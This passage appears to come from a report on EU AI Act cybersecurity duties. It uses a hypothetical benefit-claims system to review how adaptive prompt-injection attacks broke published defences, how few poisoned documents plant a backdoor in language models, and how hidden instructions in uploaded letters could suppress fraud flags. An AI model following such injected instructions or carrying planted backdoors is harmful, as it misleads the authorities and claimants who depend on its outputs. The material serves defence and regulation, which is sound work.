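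The plan also shows how easily the two meanings of the phrase can be confused. It describes frontier AI as models that "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art", where the phrase has its everyday meaning of "the most advanced". A provider who read Article 8(1) that way would think the Act required the newest model for every search.

### Key lengths as the clear case

For at least one kind of control, the state of the art can almost be expressed as a number. RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signing, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. The length of that number in bits is the key length. Researchers publicly factor ever larger test numbers, which shows how much computation an attack takes.

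Official bodies turn this evidence into tables. The BSI recommends RSA keys of at least 3,000 bits. NIST rates a 2,048-bit key at 112 bits of security and a 3,072-bit key at 128. A rating of 112 bits means that breaking the key should take roughly 2^112 basic steps. NIST stopped allowing 1,024-bit keys for new signatures by US agencies after 2013.

PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the public record for factoring RSA numbers rose twice in September 2026, after standing at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September. Each used a different AI coding agent, and the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

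A standard formula for the number field sieve, the factoring method behind the 2020 record, shows what these steps mean. For a number *N*, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

The table gives the result relative to the 896-bit record. The formula leaves out a correction term, so the figures are rough.

| Key length | Work compared with 896 bits | Position |
|---|---|---|
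| 829 bits | 0.15 times | Record from 2020 |
| 862 bits | 0.4 times | Record of 3 September 2026 |
| 896 bits | 1 | Record of 19 September 2026 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | Below NIST's minimum for new signatures since 2014 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | 112 bits of security according to NIST |

An organisation with enough machines could manage a factor of thirty, which fits Weis's warning, but a factor of 35 billion would require a much better method or a large quantum computer. If the claims company still signed its model files with a 1,024-bit key, it couldn't claim to be surprised by the September records, because the official minimum had risen more than twelve years earlier. The tables include a safety margin so that users can change their keys before an attack becomes practical.

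Every part of the definition in prEN 18228 is easy to apply to cryptographic key length. The findings are consolidated, experts broadly agree on the minimum, and a regulator can check a key's length in seconds. The minimum changes over time, so a key that was acceptable in 2005 is not acceptable now.

The company has no official table showing how many doctored letters a filter must stop, or how much effort an attacker should need to get one past it. When someone finds a better attack on RSA, cryptographers can estimate how much less work it takes to break a key, and the usual remedy is a longer key. When someone finds a better way to hide an instruction in a medical letter, the company may not know how much protection it has lost until it tests the filter again, and there may be no comparable remedy.

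## How well the best-known defences for AI systems hold up

The company has no official table for its filter, so it has to look at how similar defences held up against skilled attackers. Researchers have tested defences against evasion and prompt injection most thoroughly. Most of those defences failed, including several that had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests.

### Evasion in 2018

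Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences against adversarial examples. A leading machine-learning conference had accepted all nine that year, and their designers argued that the defences withstood attackers with full access to the model. The researchers defeated six completely and one partially while keeping to the limits each designer had set, such as how far an attacker could alter an image.

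All seven defences hid or scrambled the model's *gradient*, which shows how its output responds to small changes in the input. Standard attack programs follow the gradient to search for adversarial examples, so these defences misdirected their search. The adversarial examples still existed, and a better search found them.

The other two defences used *adversarial training*, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. Under attack, the better one got 47% of images right on a standard set of small pictures. That is far better than no defence, but a standard undefended model gets about 95% of the unaltered pictures right. Athalye and colleagues add that the method is hard to apply to larger image collections and gives only limited protection against kinds of alteration that the training left out.

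Adversarial training is probably the closest thing to an accepted practice against evasion. The claims company could train its document reader on doctored bank statements, but it couldn't guarantee that the reader would resist every new one. If an authority can get the balance directly from the bank, it doesn't need to rely on the scan.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Seven years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found much the same problem in defences for language models. The team tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, companies that would benefit if such defences worked.

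For each defence, the researchers chose an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Most of the attacks were automated and improved through trial and error. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defences.

| Approach | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add protective instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
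| Train the model to resist | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for the other two |
| Put a separate filter around the model | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

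Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through only 2% of a fixed set of known attacks.

On a selected subset of the tests, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human figure means that at least one person in a large group succeeded on each test, not that a typical participant did. But a public authority also faces a large group of people, and only one of them needs to succeed and tell the others.

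The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues didn't use the same tests for all of them. They also gave the attackers a lot of computing power and let those attacking filters see each filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not what resources that would take.

The claims company's protection has to be appropriate to the risks, so the effort needed to defeat a defence matters a great deal. An attack that takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors might well deter someone hoping for a few hundred euros a month. It would deter that person less if a fraud ring did the work once and sold the result.

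The filters can count as state of the art without working well. Nasr and colleagues consider them useful against some unsophisticated attacks, but found that stacking several of them didn't solve the problem. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also reject more legitimate letters.

### Why a fixed test set overstates a defence

Suppose the company collects 1,000 doctored letters from past frauds. It trains a filter on 800 of them and tests it on the other 200, and the filter catches 99% of the test letters. Those letters are new to the filter but come from the same frauds as the training letters. The test therefore shows how well the filter recognises tricks from past frauds, but not how well it would catch a new trick, which the next fraudster can use.

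A system that handles 99% of cases is less useful in security than in most other machine learning, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. Once they find a wording that works, they will reuse it, and it may soon account for most of the doctored letters the authority receives.

Test results can also mislead when they count single attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

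1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document reporting the developer's tests of the model, illustrates the difference. In the company's internal test, the model resisted indirect prompt injection in 99.79% of queries, so *p* is 0.21%. The formula then gives a 3% chance of at least one successful injection in 15 attempts and a 34% chance in 200.

An outside test by the security company Gray Swan, using 1,810 selected attacks, gave a less favourable result. An attacker with 15 attempts had an estimated 8.5% chance of success, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so neither result can be used to predict the other. Real attempts also aren't independent. An attacker will do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure, and worse by repeating a failed trick.

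If 200 different claimants each try once, the authority faces the same 34% chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

Fixed tests are still useful for checking that a new version of a system hasn't become worse at stopping known attacks, but they are poor evidence that it will stop new ones.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, is the clearest recent example of how much the attacker matters. On a fixed benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success. Anthropic also reports tests with an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. This attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks.

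Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on the same 40 tasks, with the models' extended reasoning switched on. "Probes" are checks that inspect incoming material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
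|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. A company choosing between them based on the first column would have picked the one that did worse against the stronger attacker.

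All the successful attacks behind the 56.87% for Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate safeguard against misuse for hacking sends some requests to that model, and in this test it diverted about 64% of all requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so the safeguard against hacking misuse had exposed the service to a different danger. The claims company should test the whole service it buys, including any model that answers requests when a safeguard triggers.

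The zero result for Fable 5.1 is encouraging but not conclusive. Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. If Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker the same way, that attacker had no training against Fable 5.1.

Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and they risk detection each time they fail. That is partly true of the claims system. A claimant can't practise on the authority's copy of the model, and every failed attempt leaves a document with a name on it. But the claimant may be able to practise on the same underlying model through an ordinary subscription.

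Attacks succeeded much less often outside coding. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded. In web browsing, 2.64% succeeded without extra safeguards, and none succeeded when Anthropic combined the probes with a second check that blocks dangerous actions. However, the browsing attacks came from tests on an older model, so nobody had adapted them to that combination.

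These figures suggest that developers are making progress. OpenAI credits adversarial training against an automated attacker, which developed from the method that withstood attacks in 2018. Nasr and colleagues consider adversarial training meaningful only if the attacks keep improving during the training. A small company that handles benefit claims can't do this on the scale of a large developer, but it can choose a model from a developer that does. It can then run its own adaptive tests on medical letters, since none of the published tests involved benefit claims.

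### Poisoning depends on the number of documents

If poisoning a model required a fixed share of its training data, an attacker would need a huge amount of text to poison one trained on billions of words, even if the share were tiny.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, in this case producing gibberish.

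The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, these 250 made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The pattern was similar in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, which is closer to what the claims company does each year. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

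This affects one of the company's possible safeguards against the letterhead attack, a cap on the share of training cases from any one doctor. If the archive holds 500,000 cases, a cap of 0.1% still allows 500 from one doctor, and that number grows with the archive. A fixed limit on the number of cases from each doctor would be safer.

The company can't assume that 250 is the threshold for its own model, though. The experiments covered simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, switching language or answering harmful requests after a trigger. Teaching a claims model to trust a letterhead might take more or fewer examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted early in training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a finished assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

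Defenders have one advantage against poisoning that they lack against prompt injection, which is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The letterhead test uses this advantage, because the ring can't change its old claims after the company designs the test. But it is hard to know what to look for, since a backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

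Poisoning and backdoor attacks also have no generally reliable defence. Nasr and colleagues list defences against them, and against membership inference, among those that later attacks have broken. The company's safeguards against the letterhead attack are still worth having, but they may not stop every attempt.

### The National Cyber Security Centre on prompt injection

NIST suggested checking AI inputs for commands much as security software checks for SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks this comparison is dangerous. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article on the centre's website, argues that the two problems are fundamentally different.

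A database treats commands and data differently, so programmers can make sure it never runs a customer's surname as a command. A language model receives the company's instructions and the claimant's letter as one stream of text, with no such boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the letter as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, which makes attacks harder but doesn't create a real boundary. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

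The article calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program with special powers that is tricked into misusing them by someone who lacks them. If a model will always be confusable, designers should limit what it can do. They should also log its actions, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may reveal the attack. Buyers should be wary of any product that promises to stop prompt injection completely.

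David C argues that no amount of training guarantees that attacks will fail, and the later figures from 2026 don't refute this. Better training has made successful attacks rarer on some tests, but the stronger attacker's results are consistent with David C's argument.

### Restricting what the system may do

David C relays a design rule from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its powers should drop to that person's level. For example, a stranger who sends an email can't delete the recipient's files, so a model reading that email shouldn't be able to either.

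CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, enforces a similar separation with ordinary software. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works. Suppose an official asks an assistant to copy the diagnosis from a medical letter into the claimant's file:

1. One model sees only the official's request and writes a plan.
2. A second model reads the letter but can't use any tools.
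3. A conventional program carries out the plan. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action against fixed rules.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the file to a stranger, it may fool the second model, but that model can't send email. The plan doesn't include that step, and the program would block any action that broke its rules. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

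According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, and the system performed its tasks about as well as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, gives a better idea of the effort required. The agents became reasonably useful only after the researchers had described in detail what each tool returns, because the planning model has to decide how to handle a tool's output before seeing it. An ordinary agent can look at the output first. The researchers consider writing these descriptions a modest task that developers do once for each set of tools. The design is probably less suited to work in which the next step depends on what a document turns out to contain.

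CaMeL would help the claims company less than these results suggest, because the main danger in the company's system is a wrong score rather than an unauthorised action. The system is supposed to read a letter and score the claim. A hidden instruction in the letter could make the second model misreport the claimant's income, and the program would pass on the false figure, because CaMeL controls where information goes but can't ensure that it is true.

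### What the law can require when no defence is reliable

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), an analysis by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published before the Act was final, acknowledges that the state of the art for securing AI models has limitations. But it notes that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole AI system, not directly to the model inside it. A provider can therefore use a vulnerable model and still comply if other measures reduce the risk enough.

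The European Commission said in an analysis of the 2021 proposal for the AI Act that for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies, "it may not be feasible to achieve compliance". The analysis isn't binding, but its reasoning fits the final Act, because Article 9(5) still requires the residual risk to be acceptable.

That leaves a provider with three options: follow good practice and document the remaining risk, narrow the system's powers or purpose, or not deploy it.

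#### Follow good practice and document the rest

prEN 18282 supports this answer in two of its guiding principles. Principle 3 contains the exception that lets a provider replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable. The drafters' reason is that AI security techniques "cannot be equally mature or available for all AI system types and contexts". Principle 4 offers no guarantee against every attack and calls for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation".

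CEN-CENELEC wrote Principle 3 as an exception for techniques that a provider can't reasonably get. Anyone can buy a prompt-injection filter, but none is reliable. A provider who installs one doesn't need the exception, yet may still be seriously vulnerable to prompt injection. Even where the exception applies, the provider must use another measure instead, and a written justification alone isn't enough.

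The term "evidence-based" in Principle 4 ought to matter more than it may seem to, because after the results of 2018 and 2025, a low attack success rate on a fixed test set is weak evidence. A provider who relies on such a result should at least explain why an adaptive test wasn't possible.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the test. Suppose the authority receives 100,000 claims a year, 500 of them contain a hidden instruction, and the company has set a limit of ten wrongful payments a year from this cause. The success rates below are Anthropic's for Fable 5.1. They come from other kinds of tasks, so the results are only illustrations:

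- At 0.1% per attempt, the rate on the fixed benchmark, the authority would make a wrongful payment about once every two years.
- At 12.80%, the rate for the stronger attacker with probes, it would make 64 a year.
- At 56.87%, the rate for the same attacker without probes, it would make 284 a year.

The company meets its limit only if fewer than 2% of the attacks succeed. If the true rate is closer to 12.80%, officials would have to catch 54 of the 64 wrongful payments by other means. A random check of one in five unflagged claims would catch about 13, even if officials detected every attack in the claims they checked, so good practice and careful documentation would not be enough to meet the limit.

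#### Narrow the system's powers or purpose

The claims system can't send emails or release payments itself, but a claim it doesn't flag goes on to payment after only routine checks. A dishonest claimant therefore wants to keep it from flagging their claim.

One rule is that a model's powers should drop to those of the person whose text it reads. A system reading a claimant's letter could then submit evidence, as the claimant can, but couldn't excuse the claimant from a check. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the system from excusing anyone, and the authority would lose most of the staff time it hoped to save.

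A milder version keeps more of the benefit. Fixed rules could choose some claims for checking based on facts such as payment size and the claimant's history, and the AI system could add claims to that list but never remove them. A hidden instruction could then suppress the system's own flag but not a flag from the rules. The authority could also get income figures from employers or the tax office, so that a false figure in a letter would no longer determine the outcome. Someone with a grudge could still try to get another person's claim flagged, but an official would see that flag.

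The company could narrow the purpose as well, for example by making the system reject claims above a certain amount.

This approach is the best one for the claims system as described because it doesn't depend on predicting the next attack. The company can also test most of it with certainty, for example by checking whether the system can remove a claim from the list. Adversarial training, probes and filters remain useful because they reduce the number of attacks that the other controls have to handle.

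#### Do not deploy the system

Sometimes narrowing a system would defeat its purpose. Suppose the authority wants the AI system to approve and pay disability claims without any official involved. The system must be able to make payments, and anyone who files a claim can put text in front of the model. Unless the company could show that adaptive attacks very rarely succeed, the remaining risk would be hard to call acceptable. David C similarly advises that a use that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not suit a language model.

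One objection is that officials also miss forged letters. A fair assessment should compare the AI system with the process it would replace. Article 9(5) doesn't mention such a comparison, but it doesn't prevent a provider from using the officials' error rate to decide what is acceptable.

The comparison has to include how errors spread. Forty officials have different habits, so a forged letter that fools one may not fool the next, but a hidden instruction that works on the model may work on every claim until somebody notices. Anthropic makes the same point about email, where one message sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. An AI system with the same average error rate as the officials could therefore lose much more money in a bad month.

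The authority could still use automation without deploying the language model. It could replace the free-text box with fixed questions, take income data from official records and use ordinary rules to pick out inconsistencies. Such a system would miss some of what a language model can find in a medical letter, but it wouldn't follow instructions hidden in the letter.

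## Who decides whether the controls were good enough

Suppose the claims company keeps the language model and starts selling its system in January 2028. Suppose also that the final cybersecurity standard tells providers to train their models to resist hidden instructions. The company rents its model from a large developer and can't retrain it, so it writes in its file that this technique was not reasonably attainable. It instead installs a filter and fixed rules that send some claims to an official regardless of the model's score.

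In May 2028 a fraud ring starts selling wording that gets past the filter. The authority pays eighty false claims before anyone notices. It then stops all automatic payments, and honest claimants wait six weeks for their money. Several people now have to decide whether the company's reason was good enough.

### The provider's own file

The company is the first to judge whether its reasons for choosing its controls were good enough. Article 11 of the AI Act requires it to prepare technical documentation before it sells the system. The documentation must cover the cybersecurity measures, include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, and list the harmonised standards that the company applied in full or in part.

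Principle 3 of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* allows alternative measures only if the provider can justify them in this documentation, so the company has to justify them from the start. But the principle doesn't specify which providers a technique must be unattainable for. Other providers may be able to retrain their models, but this company can't, partly because it chose a model whose developer doesn't allow retraining.

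The file would be more convincing if it showed that the company had compared several models, asked the developer how it had trained this one to resist attacks, and had people who knew how the filter worked try to get past it. Without that last test, the company has explained why it left out one technique but not why the substitute is adequate.

Principle 3 is also in the draft's introduction, and introductions to European standards normally contain no requirements. Under the European Commission's standardisation request, an annex to each standard must show which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act. If the company replaces a measure that one of those clauses requires, it can't be sure that it has applied the standard. It might lose the presumption of conformity on that point and have to argue directly from Article 15(5).

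### Which systems need an outside assessor

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider needs a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a member state, carries out the assessment.

The table shows the rules in Article 43 as the EU adopted them in 2024. The Digital Omnibus has since amended the article, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the older text, so providers should check the current version.

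| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometric ones, including the claims system | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system whose provider applied only part of the standards, or had none to apply | A notified body |
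| AI in most of the regulated products in Annex I | Whoever the law on that product names |

Under the Act (Springlex, 2024, an unofficial copy), the claims company must use internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The company checks its own quality management system, documentation and development process, then signs the declaration of conformity. No outsider has to read its reason for replacing the technique before the authority starts using the system.

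A face-recognition company that replaced a measure for the same reason would have to go to a notified body if the replacement meant that it had applied only part of the standard. If the high-risk rules applied today, the delay to prEN 18282 would leave providers of high-risk biometric systems with no cited cybersecurity standard to follow, so they couldn't assess themselves.

The provider has to convince the notified body, which can ask for more evidence, run its own tests and refuse a certificate. Providers can normally choose their notified body, and they pay for its work, which gives the body some reason to accommodate them. In activeMind.legal's copy of the article, the market surveillance authority instead acts as the notified body for systems that law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

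The legislators limited outside assessment because certifiers had little experience with AI, and they gave the Commission the power to extend it to the other uses in Annex III. The Commission has good reason to do so where strangers can attack a system just by uploading a document, because people who design a filter tend to test it against the attacks they designed it to stop.

### The market surveillance authority

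An official at the national market surveillance authority will probably be the first outsider to read the company's justification for its controls, after the attack. The official might learn of the attack from the company's incident report or from a complaint, which Article 85 allows anyone who suspects an infringement to submit.

Under Article 16, if an authority makes a reasoned request, a provider must demonstrate that its system conforms to the Act. The company must therefore show that the filter and the fixed rules were appropriate. The authority can demand the documentation and training data, and can ask for the source code if tests and audits prove insufficient.

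If the authority wants to order changes or take the system off the market, EU market surveillance law requires it to state the exact grounds for the order and normally to hear the company first. If the company followed a cited standard in full, the authority also has to overcome the presumption of conformity. It could show that this system fails the legal requirement anyway, or that the standard itself has shortcomings.

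The Act's main procedure for dangerous systems, in Article 79, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The six weeks without money therefore give the authority a stronger reason to use this procedure than the eighty false payments do. Article 82 also lets an authority require changes to a system that complies with the Act but still presents such a risk.

A provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. If that company has only one product, losing the right to sell it would probably do more harm than the fine.

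### What a court would ask

No court has applied Article 15(5) yet, but the European Court of Justice has ruled on a similar duty in the GDPR. In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and data on more than six million people appeared online. One of them, known in the case as VB, sued the agency for about €510 over the fear that somebody would misuse the data. A Bulgarian court dismissed the claim, partly because VB hadn't proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, the case reached the Court of Justice as Case C-340/21, and the Court ruled in December 2023.

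The European Court held that the break-in didn't in itself prove that the agency's measures were inappropriate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risks but not to eliminate every one. A national court has to identify the risks and then examine whether the measures suited them, on paper and in practice. Organisations have some discretion in choosing their measures, but a court can't simply accept an account of what they meant to do.

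The Court also reversed the burden of proof that had defeated VB, so the agency had to prove that its security was appropriate. An expert's report might help, but courts can't treat one as always necessary or always sufficient. The agency also couldn't avoid paying damages merely because criminals had caused the breach.

Much of this probably carries over to the AI Act, which also requires measures appropriate to the risks. The judgment supports the view that a successful attack doesn't automatically mean Article 15(5) was breached, despite the absolute wording of that provision's first sentence. It also suggests that a court would examine how well the filter worked rather than just accept the claims company's explanation.

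The rule on the burden of proof is harder to transfer to the AI Act. The Court took it from the GDPR's principle of accountability, under which whoever controls personal data must be able to demonstrate compliance. The Act's nearest equivalent is the duty to demonstrate conformity to an authority, but that duty doesn't mention claimants. The Act doesn't give claimants a right to damages either, so they would have to rely on another law, such as national liability rules or the product liability regime.

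The GDPR might not help the claimants who waited six weeks, because they lost time and money but no data. If the hidden instruction had made the system reveal their medical letters, C-340/21 would apply directly, and the authority, as data controller, would have to prove that its security was appropriate.

In a dispute over a fine, courts generally expect the state to prove the infringement. The company could therefore fail to convince the regulator that its system should stay on the market but still avoid a fine on the same evidence.

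If the Commission cites prEN 18282, a national court could also ask the European Court of Justice what the standard means. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about stone used under a building, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them.

### Whether the draft's criteria are objective

In the scope clause of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal". Such criteria would make it easier for regulators and courts to judge whether a defence was adequate.

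A criterion is objective if different people who apply it to the same evidence reach the same answer. "Someone who knew the filter's design has tested it" is fairly objective, but "the filter is adequate" isn't, because it only restates the question.

The standard may well leave acceptance limits to the provider, which could then choose lenient ones. In the contents list, the sub-clause headed "Acceptance criteria" starts on the same page as four other headings, so it can't be more than a few paragraphs long. That is unlikely to be enough room to set limits for systems as different as exam grading and border control, though the clause on measures may contain further criteria.

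In its request, the European Commission asks for "objectively verifiable criteria and implementable methods to assess compliance", but only "where applicable". Its instructions are more detailed for accuracy than for cybersecurity. Standards must make providers select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics, and must establish specific metrics for certain systems where justified. The three sentences on cybersecurity require standards to cover everything in Article 15(5) and take account of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. A standard could arguably meet the cybersecurity instructions without any measure of resistance to attack.

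The European Commission will apply a stricter checklist when it reviews the finished standard. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it said that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the "competence or resources" of the company.

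Principle 3 fits this checklist badly. If a technique can count as "not reasonably attainable" because a company can't afford it, two companies could sell identical systems and only the poorer one could claim the exception. The drafters could fix this by basing the exception on the technique's maturity and requiring the substitute to achieve a comparable result in the same test.

Discussing the draft that became the standard on quality management, Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that these standards may not allow arbitrary decisions by the provider, such as selecting from a list of controls in ISO/IEC 27001. A standard can still offer several measures, but it then needs rules for choosing among them. The Commission's request allows this, since it asks for a range of technical options that a provider can assess in light of its system's purpose.

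When the Commission reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. The enquiry on prEN 18282 came fifteen months later, so the drafters had time to respond.

People outside the committees cannot easily find out what reviewers thought of the May 2026 text. National members submit their comments through the standards system, whose rules restrict working documents to participating bodies. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

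### When the standard falls behind

The draft reached the enquiry three years after the Commission's request in May 2023. If the standard is published in January 2027 as listed, the whole process will have taken about three years and eight months.

The listed date is already later than planned. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed AI drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, 47 days after the listed publication date. If publication is delayed by two months, the Commission may have to extend the request or issue a new one.

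Attackers keep working while standards are written and revised. Seven months after the draft went out for comment, AISI found that AI models could break into a hardened network. A revision that took as long as the first edition would appear in 2030.

The Commission's Blue Guide explains that harmonised standards don't replace the legal requirements and that manufacturers remain responsible for assessing the risks of their products. When a new edition replaces an old one, the Commission normally sets a date on which the old edition stops giving a presumption of conformity. Until then, the claims company could rely on the old edition, but ignoring a well-known attack that the old edition doesn't cover would be unwise.

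If nobody revises an outdated standard, a member state or the European Parliament can make a *formal objection*. The Commission then decides whether to maintain the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. A company or a claimant can't start this procedure, though either could try to persuade a government to. If the Commission restricted the citation, biometric providers would need a notified body for the restricted part.

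The Commission can also write its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, for instance if the standards bodies miss their deadline and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Following these also gives a presumption of conformity. Providers that don't follow them must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent, which is a clearer test than Principle 3's. If that test applied, the claims company would have to show that its filter and fixed rules protect claimants as well as a retrained model would.

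The European Commission said in its February reply that it wasn't planning any common specifications despite the delays. It was considering guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. The procedures for standardisation requests and formal objections may also change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports on a Commission proposal to replace the regulation that governs them.

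Benchmarks could be updated more quickly than standards. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Resistance to attack could count as one, although the paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity. The standard could then set the test method, and a benchmark could supply the latest attacks every few months.

This arrangement is legally difficult because the Commission's request requires the binding references in a standard to be "clear and specific", and a reference to whatever the benchmark contains next year is neither. It would also let the benchmark's owner change what providers are legally expected to do. A fixed list of attacks would make the filter look more effective than it is, so the benchmark would need an attacker that adapts to each defence.

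A good benchmark would help the official who reads the claims company's file, even if it had no legal force. If similar filters stopped 80% of adaptive attacks and the company's stopped 30%, the company would struggle to argue that it had done what was reasonably attainable.

### Legal certainty against keeping pace

Critics of terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonably attainable" can point to the claims company, which in January 2028 has to decide how much protection to buy and learns whether it decided correctly only after an attack. One country's regulator may accept its reason while another's rejects it. Large companies can hire lawyers to prepare for this, but a small company may spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on testing, or stay out of the market.

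Supporters can reply that precise rules would have become outdated. If the Commission had fixed a limit in May 2023, that limit would reflect the attacks of that time. Attackers can also use precise rules to learn what to expect. The GDPR's loose wording dates from 2016, and the Court could still use it to assess a hack from 2019.

Both sides have a point, but they are partly talking about different things. Nobody can specify a level of protection that will still be adequate in five years. Specifying the evidence a provider must produce is much easier: how much the testers know about the defence, how many attempts they get, who they are, and when they must test again. Such rules go out of date slowly. In 2018, researchers were already testing defences against attackers who knew the design, and that is still the right way to test them.

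prEN 18282 has headings for some of these rules, including attacker knowledge and the events that trigger new tests. If the requirements under them are specific, the company will at least know what to put in its file, even though it can't be certain that a regulator will accept the result. If they only tell the provider to make suitable assumptions, the company will have gained very little.

### Who writes the standard and who can read it

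The drafters' choice of words can determine the outcome of such cases, so it matters who they are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and have consultants disclose their clients. It also wanted the committee's minutes and working documents published.

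The European Commission replied that the work requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. This is fairly weak evidence because an "independent" expert may still have clients in the industry. The Commission has no official statistics. The committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

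The Commission has some oversight of the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in the committee at the time of the reply. They can advise on the law and warn of problems, but they don't vote or write the text.

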